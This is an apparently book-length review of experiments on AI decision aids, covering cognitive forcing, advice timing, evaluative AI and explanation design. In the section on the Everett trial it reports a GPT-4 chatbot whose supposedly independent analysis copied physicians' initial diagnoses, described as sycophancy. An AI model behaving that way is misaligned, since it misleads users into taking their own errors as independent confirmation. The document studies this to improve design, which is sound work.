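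Some evidence suggests that people hold on to answers they feel sure of. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyzed 206 trials in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. The odds of adopting the AI's answer were 42% lower for each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, so a 50% chance of switching would become 37% with one more point of confidence. The analysis controlled for whether the person and the AI were right. But it was post hoc and covered only 27 participants, and nobody manipulated their confidence, so it doesn't show that writing an answer down makes people hold on to it.

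### The meal experiment

In the best-known test of these timings, a 2021 experiment, Buçinca and colleagues asked people to make meals lower in carbohydrates. They borrowed the idea of cognitive forcing from medicine, where it takes the form of checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

The researchers recruited 260 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analysed the answers of 199. Most of those excluded had repeatedly chosen to remove an ingredient that wasn't on the plate. For each photographed meal, participants picked an ingredient to remove and then a replacement, each from its own list of about ten. Someone guessing would get the first choice right 10% of the time and both right 1% of the time.

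The simulated AI was right on 75% of the questions. On the others, it failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. For example, it might miss the rice on a plate of rice, chicken and carrots, and suggest replacing the carrots. The screen listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so a participant could have caught the error by noticing that rice was missing.

Each participant answered 12 scored questions with one interface and 12 with another. One interface had no AI. Two gave the AI's suggestion and explanation at once, one of them with a line about the AI's confidence. The other three were cognitive forcing designs:

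- "On demand" hid the suggestion and explanation behind a button.
- "Update" asked for an unaided answer, then showed the AI's suggestion and let people change their minds.
- "Wait" displayed the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.

The table gives the share of participants' first choices, the ingredient to remove, that were correct.

| Questions | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Cognitive forcing |
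|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (calculated) | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%. The share of people who made some other mistake barely changed (27% and 26%), so those who stopped following the AI mostly found the right answer. But people in the forcing condition still did far worse on these questions than people who had no AI.

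Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between forcing and ordinary explanations. If forcing helped on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong and overall accuracy stayed the same, it must have done some harm on the rest. The last row of the table is calculated from the other two. With forcing, accuracy where the AI was right is (57 − 0.25 × 27) ÷ 0.75, or 67%. The implied loss is about 5 points, and the figures for getting both choices right give a similar loss. This estimate is rough because the published averages have standard errors of 2 to 4 points, and the true loss could be anywhere from nothing to more than 10 points. If the estimates are right, the break-even rule implies that a gain of 19 points and a loss of 5 would cancel out with an AI that is right about 79% of the time, and that forcing would lower team accuracy with a more accurate AI.

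The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show which one a designer should choose. It does suggest that answering first offers limited protection. Before they saw the AI's suggestion, people in the update group should have correctly answered about 49% of the questions where the advice was wrong, as people without AI did. If their final accuracy was close to the 27% for the three forcing designs combined, they gave up almost half of their correct answers. The participants were online workers with no stake in the answers, and they evidently didn't defend their first choices very hard.

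### Unpopular designs

Buçinca and colleagues expected participants to dislike the designs that forced them to think. On five-point scales, participants rated these designs as more complex than ordinary explanations (2.95 against 2.64). They also trusted and liked the forcing designs slightly less (3.72 against 3.91 for trust, 3.62 against 3.78 for liking), but neither difference was statistically significant. Correlations supported the expectation more strongly. When the AI was wrong, people who trusted and liked the system more did worse, and people who found the task harder were better at spotting the right ingredient.

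Buçinca and colleagues read this as a trade-off between how acceptable a design is and how well it works. But the correlations may partly reflect differences between people. Someone who trusts the AI will follow it more often with any interface, including when it is wrong. User complaints about a remedy are therefore not enough to conclude that it works. Low ratings are still a practical problem, because people may avoid a system they dislike.

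Jessica Hullman, writing on a statistics blog, is cautious about this kind of finding. She thinks such findings can have an air of "small nudge, big effect" that hides differences in why people don't think and how they respond to an interruption. She thinks the harder problems are probably those where people reason deliberately but from mistaken beliefs. A pause won't help a doctor who has considered the film carefully but is wrong about what an old scar looks like.

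Hullman also suggests using the effect of a forcing function as a baseline for more complicated remedies, because it shows how much people gain just from paying attention. For example, an interactive explanation that makes the doctor click through four panels also interrupts her. If it beats a static explanation, either the panels or the interruption could be responsible. To separate the two effects, an evaluator could add an arm in which the doctor gets the static explanation after a pause of the same length.

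### Delay and advice on request

The 30-second wait in the meal experiment followed earlier work on slow algorithms. In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) gave people an algorithm's advice on simple visual recognition tasks and varied how long it took to respond. With slower responses, participants followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less. This is better than general suspicion, which would have made them follow both less. *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (Park, 2020) analysed interviews in which participants described using the wait to think about how they and the algorithm had each arrived at an estimate, and to compare the two.

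A delay can also make people trust the algorithm less. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 participants. People judged slow predictions from algorithms to be less accurate and were less willing to rely on them, but they judged slow predictions from humans to be more accurate.

More recent research on AI response times suggests that people may now judge some machines the way they judge humans. Slower answers can seem more thoughtful, and Washington Square News (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Tan, as saying that a designer who wanted a model to seem more powerful than it is "could just make it slow". Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn’t Always Perceived as Better* raises the worry that people will trust slow systems too much, whether or not the output is better. This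 is only a guess, but the 2020 result may differ because a pause before a chatbot's reply looks more like thought than a pause before a number does.

A delay therefore gives the doctor time to think, but it may also raise or lower her opinion of the AI for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. The message in the meal experiment, "AI is processing the image", could have encouraged this second effect, since the simulated AI had nothing to process. It would be more honest to tell the doctor that the recommendation is ready and will appear in 30 seconds so that she can look at the film first. A 30-second delay per patient adds 50 minutes for every 100 patients, and the doctor gains nothing from it if she already studies every film before she looks at the recommendation.

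There is less evidence on advice that people have to request. The meal experiment found no significant difference between having people click a button to see the advice and the other forcing designs. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, consulting the AI was optional, but physicians offered flawed advice still did worse than those offered error-free advice. A button probably helps little when clicking it is the quickest way to finish a case.

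### When experts answer first

Professionals have more reason than online workers to stand by a first answer. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists employed by Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present in each image. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis, then clicked to see the output and could revise their diagnosis. The output showed a confidence score for every finding, with a red triangle beside those that scored at least 60%.

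| Result | Advice at once | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Marked a finding present when the AI flagged it | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right (clearer findings) | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong (clearer findings) | 62% | 66% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Images on which the AI seemed useful | 36% | 17% |

"Clearer findings" are those on which radiologists seldom disagree, so the correct answer is more certain. The radiologists who had the advice from the start agreed with the AI more often than the other group did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The two groups had about the same overall accuracy, below the AI's 94%. Accuracy is a weak measure here because only 7% of the findings were present, so a radiologist who marked nothing would have scored 93%.

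The red triangles show the anchoring more clearly. A finding that the AI rates at 62% confidence is hardly more likely to be real than one at 58%, but only the first gets a triangle. Radiologists who saw the advice immediately marked 48% of the findings just above the threshold for a triangle as present and 20% of those just below it, a jump of 28 points. In the group that answered first, the jump was 15 points. That group had made nearly all of its diagnoses before seeing any triangles, so a jump of about that size probably reflects differences between the findings themselves. The remaining 13 points are a reasonable estimate of the triangles' effect.

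Anchoring was mostly confined to less serious findings. When the AI flagged a finding that needed immediate care, the two groups marked it present at nearly the same rate, 67% and 65%. For the other findings, the rates were 76% and 65%. The researchers suggest that the radiologists may have put more effort into the critical findings. They made this comparison after seeing the main results.

Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice almost never changed their minds. They revised 70 of 10,560 judgements, including about 5% of those where they disagreed with the AI. Fogliato and colleagues attribute this to the effort of reopening a finished analysis, and cite research on sunk costs and confirmation bias on why people find it hard to reverse decisions. That effort would also explain why these radiologists felt that the AI slowed them down, although both groups took about 190 seconds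 per image on average.

These differences are uncertain because the groups had only eleven and eight participants. The researchers used a lenient significance threshold of 0.1, which the difference between 71% and 65% met with a p-value of 0.07. In earlier experiments with laypeople, Green and Chen found a marginal gain from asking for a prediction first, but Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton found no effect of the order on anchoring or performance.

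*Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, by Yin, Ngiam and colleagues, reports a clearer benefit from delaying the advice. Physicians diagnosed cases with no AI, with advice shown alongside the clinical information, or with advice shown after an initial diagnosis. Diagnostic quality was best when the advice came after the initial diagnosis and worst without AI. Physicians who diagnosed first processed the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasons. They were better at telling correct from incorrect advice, and they gained more from good advice that contradicted them, the opposite of the result for the veterinary radiologists.

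One difference is that the physicians were thinking aloud. As the fat-content experiment suggested, talking through a decision may itself make people think harder. It could have led them to reconsider a diagnosis they would otherwise have left alone. If so, answering first might achieve less in a quiet reading room.

Immediate advice may also distract people from information the AI lacks. The veterinary radiologists had no clinical histories, but doctors usually do. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper, reports an experiment in which radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without AI predictions and patient histories. Without AI, the history helped most in the cases where it had most to add. When the AI's prediction was also on the screen, radiologists engaged less with the history, and the pattern reversed. Some reduction is rational, since a good prediction leaves less for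 the history to add, but this reduction was about 2.6 times what the researchers' statistical benchmark would justify. The experiment did not compare timings, but the result is a good reason to let a doctor read the history before the recommendation appears.

Patients may also prefer that physicians make an independent assessment before looking at the AI's output. In an experiment with written scenarios, *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (2026) found that people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the physician followed this order.

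### When the AI sees the doctor's answer

A person's judgment can also anchor a chatbot's answer. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 70 physicians, almost all in internal medicine, who had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. They used a version of GPT-4 that was instructed to analyse each case independently and then write a synthesis, listing where it and the physician agreed and disagreed and commenting on each diagnosis.

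In one arm, 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the other, 43 physicians answered first using conventional resources such as PubMed or Google. They pasted the case and their answers into the chatbot, then kept or revised them. Their first answers also served as the baseline for work without AI.

Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% with the AI second and 85% with the AI first, while the AI alone scored 87%. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The researchers had planned for enough cases to detect a 10-point difference, so they could easily have missed a smaller advantage for either order.

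Physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on "clinically actionable decisions" (the final diagnosis and the next steps) than those who saw it second. These decisions were worth 4 of the 19 marks for each case, so the advantage was about a third of a mark. This score was one of several secondary outcomes. The statistical test also appears to treat every case as independent, although each physician contributed several, which would make the result look more certain than it is. Order was not the only difference between the arms, because the synthesis appeared automatically when the AI came second but was optional when the AI came first.

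The transcripts suggested that a chatbot's second opinion might be worth less when the chatbot has already seen the physician's answers. The facilitator of the sessions noticed that the AI's "independent" analysis seemed to borrow from those answers. In a post hoc check of 58 cases, 29 from each arm, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the AI had seen the physician's answers and 3% when it had not. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The gap in diagnoses is too large to dismiss, although the sample covered only two of the six patient cases and another language model judged which phrases matched.

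Everett and colleagues connect this with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. This could seriously mislead a physician who enters a wrong diagnosis, because if she then finds it on the AI's list, she will probably take the match as independent confirmation. The AI's list had room for only five diagnoses, so if it repeated her three, it could add at most two others.

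The system's instructions already told the model to complete its analysis before considering the physician's answers, but the analysis was still not independent of them. A safer design would send the model the case alone, save its analysis, and only then pass on the physician's answers for comparison. An image classifier like the one at Mars doesn't have this problem, because it never receives the radiologist's diagnosis.

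Copying also distorts measures of reliance that leave out cases where the recommendation matches the first answer. If the AI has copied a physician's mistake, these measures leave out that case, so the results omit the harm.

The researchers planted no errors in the AI's advice, so the trial did not measure overreliance directly and can't show how either order would perform when the chatbot is badly wrong. A physician who would score 75% alone usually does well to follow a chatbot that scores 87%. After physicians saw the AI's second opinion, scores on actionable decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, and those 12 are the nearest thing to evidence of harm.

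### Why the results differ

The AI's accuracy explains part of the pattern. In the meal experiment, where the AI was right 75% of the time, the gains and losses from forcing roughly cancelled out. Immediate advice gave slightly better results with the chatbot and with the veterinary AI, which was right 94% of the time. Neither advantage was statistically significant, but both are in the direction that the break-even rule predicts. For example, on the clearer findings, the veterinary radiologists who answered first did 4 points better when the AI was wrong and 2 points worse when it was right. At those rates, answering first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were right less than two thirds of the time.

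The physicians in the study by Yin and colleagues don't fit this pattern, because they rejected more of the bad advice and also made better use of the good advice. A remedy that does both is worth having however accurate the AI is.

Expertise also affects how people use AI advice, but not always in the same way. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. Asking people who underweight AI advice to commit to an answer before seeing it could make them discount it even more.

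Other radiologists readily followed bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which gave the radiologists good reason to trust the rest.

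A hospital therefore can't infer from its doctors' seniority whether they follow an aid too much or too little. It would do better to measure both errors with its current interface before deciding when to show the aid's advice. If doctors rarely accept the aid's corrections, making them answer before seeing the advice is likely to help only if something also prompts them to reconsider.

Making disagreement visible could provide that prompt. At Mars, radiologists who had already answered had to compare their own check marks with the AI's red triangles across 33 findings, with a confidence score but no reasons for each triangle. The radiologists revised about one disputed judgement in twenty. Everett's physicians received a table showing where they and the chatbot agreed and disagreed, with comments on each diagnosis, and had to decide whether to keep or revise their answers. Of the 43 who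 answered first, 14 did not talk to the chatbot again, and all 14 still revised their answers.

The two experiments differ in many other ways, including the type of AI, the kind of case and the participants' attitude to the technology, so the display may not be the cause. An evaluator could test the display's effect by having everyone answer first and then showing only half of them a list of where they and the AI disagree. Fogliato and colleagues suggest an interface in which radiologists review just the findings on which they and the AI differ. The doctor who has written "heart failure" might then see her diagnosis next to the aid's "pneumonia", along with the blood test that would help her decide between them.

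## Withholding the recommendation or part of the explanation

Delaying a recommendation still leaves the doctor with an answer to accept or reject. Some researchers think seeing that answer causes much of the bias, because people then look for reasons to agree with it and neglect the alternatives. They therefore omit the recommendation. The aid still analyses the X-ray and the blood test, but it shows only how each finding supports or counts against each possible diagnosis, and the doctor has to combine the findings herself. Other designers keep the recommendation but remove part of the explanation, hoping the doctor will work out the missing part.

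### Miller's case for evaluative AI

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-Driven Decision Support*, Miller (2023) proposes "evaluative AI", decision support that gives evidence for and against the options but makes no recommendation. He illustrates the difference with two hypothetical friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you have in mind and tells you what speaks for and against it. Miller thinks that explainable AI has so far resembled Bluster, and that cognitive forcing adds a pause before the recommendation.

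One of his complaints is that the explanation of a recommendation is one-sided. If the aid recommends "pneumonia", it gives reasons for pneumonia and perhaps against heart failure. A doctor who suspects heart failure gets no help checking whether she might be right, and she can't choose which diagnoses to get feedback on.

A recommendation also means she has to explain the AI's output as well as the patient's symptoms. Miller draws on research by Gary Klein and colleagues, who found that experts use intuition to narrow a problem down to a few likely options and then look for evidence about each. So unlike some followers of the dual-process account, he doesn't want to suppress fast, intuitive thinking. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best decisions came from those who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Trainees who fixed on their first idea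 did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better.

Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions, which the doctor would use like this:

1. She examines the lesion and the patient's history.
2. The tool narrows seven possible diagnoses down to three and highlights them, without indicating which is most likely.
3. She picks one to explore, say basal cell carcinoma.
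4. The tool lists the evidence for it (the lesion is on the back, has a typical colour, shows scarring and sometimes bleeds) and against it (the lesion is asymmetric, itches and has recently changed colour).
5. She does the same for the other diagnoses and compares them, adding anything she knows that the tool doesn't.
6. She makes the diagnosis and records her reasons, including why she rejected the alternatives.

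Miller intends this for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where there is time to explore. A doctor with one puzzling patient fits that description, but a doctor who reads a hundred chest X-rays a day probably doesn't.

### Weight of evidence

A tool of this kind needs a way to calculate how strongly each finding counts for or against a diagnosis. One option is the weight of evidence, which for a finding *e* and a hypothesis *h* is:

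weight of evidence = log[P(*e*|*h*) / P(*e*|not *h*)]

P(*e*|*h*) is the probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true, and P(*e*|not *h*) is its probability if the hypothesis is false. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, and a negative weight counts against it.

Suppose that 60% of patients with pneumonia have a fever, compared with 20% of similar patients without pneumonia. The ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3, and its natural logarithm, the weight, is about 1.1. A fever therefore multiplies the odds of pneumonia by three. If the doctor put the chance of pneumonia at 20% before taking the patient's temperature, the odds were 1 to 4. With a fever they become 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. Without a fever, the ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5, the weight is about −0.7, and the probability falls to 11%.

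Because each weight is a logarithm, the weights of several findings can be added. If the patient also has swollen ankles, which occur in 10% of patients with pneumonia and 30% of those without, the second weight is −1.1. This cancels out the weight for fever and returns the probability to 20%. Adding is correct only if the findings are independent, both among patients with pneumonia and among those without. Fever and a raised white cell count tend to occur together, so adding both weights would count some of the same evidence twice.

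The weight also leaves out how common the disease is. If the chance of pneumonia starts at 1%, the same fever raises it to about 3%, but the bar on the screen is just as long. A doctor who simply picks the diagnosis with the longest bars will choose rare diseases too often.

In *Towards the New XAI* (2024), Le, Miller and colleagues built a tool of this kind around the weight of evidence. Their formula for a person's overall judgement multiplies the weight of each piece of evidence by a number for its importance. A dermatologist looking at a photograph of a lesion, for example, could set this number to zero for dense hair, which is irrelevant to the diagnosis even if the model has learned to use it. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) extends the method to images and demonstrates it by displaying evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses.

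### Two tests with different results

Le and colleagues tested their tool with 302 online participants, who judged whether 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six features of each house, such as its age and location, and divided 100 points among the three prices according to how likely each seemed. One group also saw the AI's prediction and the weight of evidence for it. A second group saw the same weights without the prediction and had to guess which price the weights referred to. The third group saw no prediction but could look up the weights for every price, as in evaluative AI.

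| Result | Recommendation and its evidence | Evidence for an unnamed price | Evidence for every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Minutes to finish | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

Showing people evidence for every price made them much less likely to agree with the AI's wrong predictions and slightly more likely to reject its correct ones. This was a good trade in the experiment because the researchers had chosen the houses so that the AI was wrong on 6 of the 12. Accuracy rose by at most 21 percentage points on the houses the AI got wrong, since people who avoided its wrong price could still pick another wrong one, and fell by 7 points on those it got right. By the break-even rule, this gain and loss cancel out when the AI is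 right about 76% of the time. They would lower team accuracy by about one point with the doctor's aid, which is right for 80 of 100 patients, and by about five points with an aid that is right 95% of the time.

The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between people's confidence in their answer and the outcome, counted as 1 if they were right and 0 if they were wrong. People with evidence for every price were better calibrated than the others, and Le and colleagues treat their lower score as evidence of better decisions. But no group was well calibrated. All had average scores above 0.25, which is what someone would score by putting 50 points on her chosen price every time, however often she was right.

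They also didn't feel more in control than people who got recommendations, and they reported about the same levels of trust and difficulty. This doesn't fit Miller's argument about control very well, although each participant saw only one version and had nothing to compare it with.

In a follow-up, Le and colleagues had 95 new participants explain each answer in writing. Participants shown evidence for every price referred to the evidence more often than the other groups, who relied more on the features of the house and their own knowledge. Those shown evidence for every price also noticed when two prices had similar support, which a single recommendation would have hidden. But for one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price and strong evidence counted against a high one. Every participant in the group chose "medium", but the correct answer was "high".

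Anyone could therefore reconstruct the missing recommendation, right or wrong, by adding up the bars for each option. All the options were equally likely to begin with in this experiment, so the AI's prediction was the option with the highest total weight.

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations are often unfaithful because they come from a second, approximate model. Unfaithful evidence could do more damage when the doctor sees nothing else. Faithful evidence can also mislead. The weights in the house experiment came from the same probabilities as the AI's prediction, and they misled people because the AI was wrong about the house.

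Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found a less encouraging result. His 375 participants in Germany estimated how likely each of four people was to earn more than the median income, given 20 characteristics such as age, education and working hours. They received £3 and could earn up to £6 more for accurate estimates. The AI, a simple statistical model, was right about 15 of the 20 people in the pool. Kornowicz added written descriptions of the evidence because participants in a pretest had trouble understanding bar charts.

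| Group | Brier score (lower is better) | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence only, shown at once | 0.185 | 56 |
| Evidence only, behind buttons (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

The evaluative AI group had the worst average score, close to the 0.25 that someone would get by always answering 50%. However, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and the scores are noisy because each person made only four estimates. The experiment found no sign of a benefit, though it can't rule out a small one.

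The buttons may be part of the reason, since 34 of the 91 people in the evaluative AI group skipped at least some of the evidence. Le's participants saw evidence for one of the prices from the start. In the Kornowicz experiment, the group that saw the evidence at once is the closest match to Le's tool. That group did slightly better than the one given both the recommendation and the evidence. Le and colleagues found a difference in the same direction, but the difference in the Kornowicz experiment could also be due to chance.

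The AI's accuracy probably matters too. Kornowicz's AI was right 75% of the time, which is almost exactly the accuracy at which the figures from the house experiment would predict no net effect. The tasks differ too much for this comparison to be strong evidence, but it does mean the two results don't necessarily conflict.

Kornowicz also asked people how they had reached their estimates. Those without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 characteristics, such as a university degree, while those with evaluative AI mentioned 1.6. He suspects that people left some of the thinking to the AI, even though it gave them no answer. But some people may have weighed the arguments carefully and just written that they had looked at the pros and cons.

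### Explanations without a recommendation

Deleting the recommendation from an ordinary explainable system takes less work than building a tool that gives evidence for every option, but it was the worst of the three designs in the house experiment. Participants who didn't know which price the evidence referred to rejected 41% of the AI's correct predictions, and they rated the aid worse than the other groups did on every question. By the break-even rule, this design would beat an ordinary recommendation only if the AI were wrong more than half the time.

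Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, had more success with explanations that people could easily apply. Their participants looked at pairs of meals and decided which contained more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each question depended on one nutrition fact, and the explanation stated that fact, for instance that avocados are a significant source of fat. A participant who saw avocado in one of the meals still had to work out the answer, but could do so in one step.

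The researchers also measured whether people learned anything, using a separate experiment for each design. Every participant answered three questions about each of eight facts. They answered the first without help, to measure what they already knew. On the second, they had the AI's help for some of the facts, picked at random for each participant, and no help before answering for the others. They answered the third without help, to measure what they had learned.

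| Design | Participants | Better decisions with help? | Learned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation at once | 251 | Yes | No |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 268 | Yes | No |
| Explanation only | 221, then 300 in a replication | Yes | Yes |

Gajos and Mamykina attribute the learning to deeper engagement. People can follow a recommendation without taking in the explanation, but if they get only the explanation, they must understand it to reach a decision. Gajos and Mamykina expected that answering first would also help people learn, but it didn't, possibly because participants who had already answered only checked whether the AI agreed. Similarly, Dey and colleagues had found that people using a map that showed their position navigated equally well with or without arrows at the turns, but learned more about their surroundings without the arrows.

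The simulated AI was always right, although the instructions warned participants that it might not be. The experiments therefore can't show whether people who get only an explanation are better at catching the AI's errors. A false explanation, such as a claim that cucumbers are a significant source of fat, might mislead people as much as a false recommendation. Participants also took the learning test in the same session as the help, so it is unclear how long the knowledge lasted. Lasting knowledge would help junior doctors, who will sometimes have to work without the aid.

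The contrast with the house experiment suggests that an explanation shown alone needs to give people information they can use without knowing the AI's answer. People can apply a fact such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat" to the meals in front of them. An unlabelled bar chart describes the AI's reasoning about an answer that people can't see, and many of Le's participants ignored it. A heat map over the lower left lung would have the same problem if it were shown without the diagnosis.

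### Partial explanations

In two studies reported in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong and colleagues (2025) kept the recommendation and left out part of the explanation. In one, 264 participants looked for the shortest path through a network with connections of different lengths. In the other, 210 participants corrected spelling and grammar mistakes in short texts. In both, the AI suggested a solution with no explanation, a partial one or a full one.

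Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This doesn't fit well with the idea that gaps help by making people think, because if the effort of filling a gap helped more than the missing information, partial explanations should have reduced overreliance the most. The results are what we would expect if people simply use whatever information they get to check the suggestion.

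The tasks made checking fairly easy. If the AI suggests a path of length 14 and the full explanation lists the lengths of all the alternatives, including one of 12, the error is obvious. A partial explanation might omit that alternative. The cost-benefit account predicts that full explanations will help in tasks like these. Partial explanations might do relatively better where people would skim a long explanation, but that would need its own experiment.

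Leaving out part of the explanation may still have helped somewhat, but less than the loss of information hurt. An experimenter could test this by giving two groups the same full explanation, but having one group work out part of it before that part appears. If that group rejected more wrong suggestions, and both groups had the same amount of time, the extra thinking would be the likely reason.

De Jong and colleagues suggest that partial explanations could be useful where reducing overreliance is critical, as in medical diagnosis. Their results, though, imply that a hospital should show doctors the full explanation if they can check it. People who enjoy effortful thinking (those with a high "need for cognition") gained more from the explanations. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, warns that designs meant to make people reason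 for themselves may not help everyone.

### The costs of leaving the answer out

Miller expects evaluative AI to be more work, and he concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. So far, the extra work looks modest. Le's participants took no longer without a recommendation. Kornowicz's evaluative AI group took about 10 seconds longer per estimate than people who saw only a recommendation, which would add about 17 minutes for every 100 patients. But the group with both a recommendation and evidence was slower still. People seem to spend the extra time reading the evidence, so removing the recommendation may not slow down a hospital that already shows explanations. Ratings of mental effort also hardly differed, although four estimates are a weak test of fatigue.

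A more serious drawback is that people lose good advice. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje et al., 2026), delaying the AI's input and showing it only selectively reduced overreliance, but people also disregarded correct advice more often. Removing the recommendation altogether would probably have at least as strong an effect. If the AI is much better than the doctor and she has no information that it lacks, making her combine the evidence gives the harder part of the job to the less capable of the two.

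Evaluative AI could also encourage confirmation bias. A doctor who chooses which diagnoses to explore may look up the evidence for pneumonia, find plenty and never check the evidence for heart failure. Even if she checks both, she can dismiss evidence against the diagnosis she favors, such as by deciding that swollen ankles are unimportant in this patient. The importance numbers in Le's formula allow this. But an experienced dermatologist needs the same freedom to ignore dense hair in a photograph, so removing that freedom wouldn't clearly be an improvement.

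We learn little from the experiments about how often this happens. When Kornowicz's participants opened the evidence for one side, they usually opened the evidence for the other within a few seconds. That is mildly reassuring, but they may not have weighed it fairly, and they were judging strangers' incomes, about which they had no prior opinion to defend. Neither Kornowicz nor Le recorded what participants believed before they saw the evidence. A better test would have doctors write down a first diagnosis, then show them all the same evidence and measure whether they gave more weight to findings that supported their diagnosis. The interface could also show the strongest evidence against a diagnosis as soon as the doctor selects that diagnosis, which would prompt her to do what the best trainee anaesthetists did unprompted.

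A compromise is to show a shortlist of likely answers, which gives people some of the AI's knowledge without singling out one answer. Kornowicz cites an experiment by Cresswell and colleagues in which people classified images more accurately when the AI gave them such a list. The lists came from conformal prediction, a method that includes enough options to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. A shortlist is less useful when there are only two possible answers, such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", because it either names one, which is a recommendation, or includes both, which gives the doctor no help in choosing.

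Miller also suggests a tool that shows nothing until the doctor has chosen and intervenes only if it disagrees strongly enough. This would preserve some of the benefit of an accurate aid without interrupting her in most cases. But Fogliato and colleagues found that radiologists at Mars who had already made up their minds almost never changed them, and this tool would face the same difficulty. For the intervention to work, it would have to include the evidence against her diagnosis, and she would have to be willing to read it.

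## Choosing the form of the explanation

Most designers will keep the recommendation and show an explanation with it. The cost-benefit account suggests choosing a form that makes spotting a wrong answer easier than solving the case alone. A heat map over the lower left lung often doesn't do this, because the doctor still has to study the film to tell pneumonia from an old scar. If the aid instead showed last year's film with the same patch on it, she could tell which it was in seconds.

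### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues designed a task in which they could vary the effort needed to check an AI's answer. Online participants had to find which of a maze's four exits could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot studies (83.5%). In some conditions the AI also showed its path to the exit. When its suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully would find the mistake.

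The five studies had 731 participants in total, and the second and third reused data from earlier ones.

| Study | New participants | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Maze size, and whether people saw the AI's path highlighted | The path reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes |
| 2 | 170 | Path highlighted on the maze or written out ("left, up, right...") | Less overreliance with the highlighted path |
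| 3 | 31 | How obvious the path made the AI's mistake | No overreliance when the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | Less overreliance with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | How much pay people would give up for an explanation | More for harder mazes and for highlighted paths |

In the smallest mazes, 10 squares by 10, people could find the exit so easily that seeing the AI's path saved them little work. In the largest, 50 by 50, tracing a highlighted path was much easier than searching for one. Accuracy also rose in the largest mazes, so people did not cancel out the benefit of catching the AI's errors by rejecting too many of its correct suggestions. The researchers had expected a benefit in the medium-sized mazes too, but found none.

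The written path contained the same information as the highlighted one, but people had to map each word onto the maze. They accepted about as many wrong suggestions with the written path as with no explanation. An accurate and complete explanation can therefore fail to help people reject wrong suggestions if it is tedious to check.

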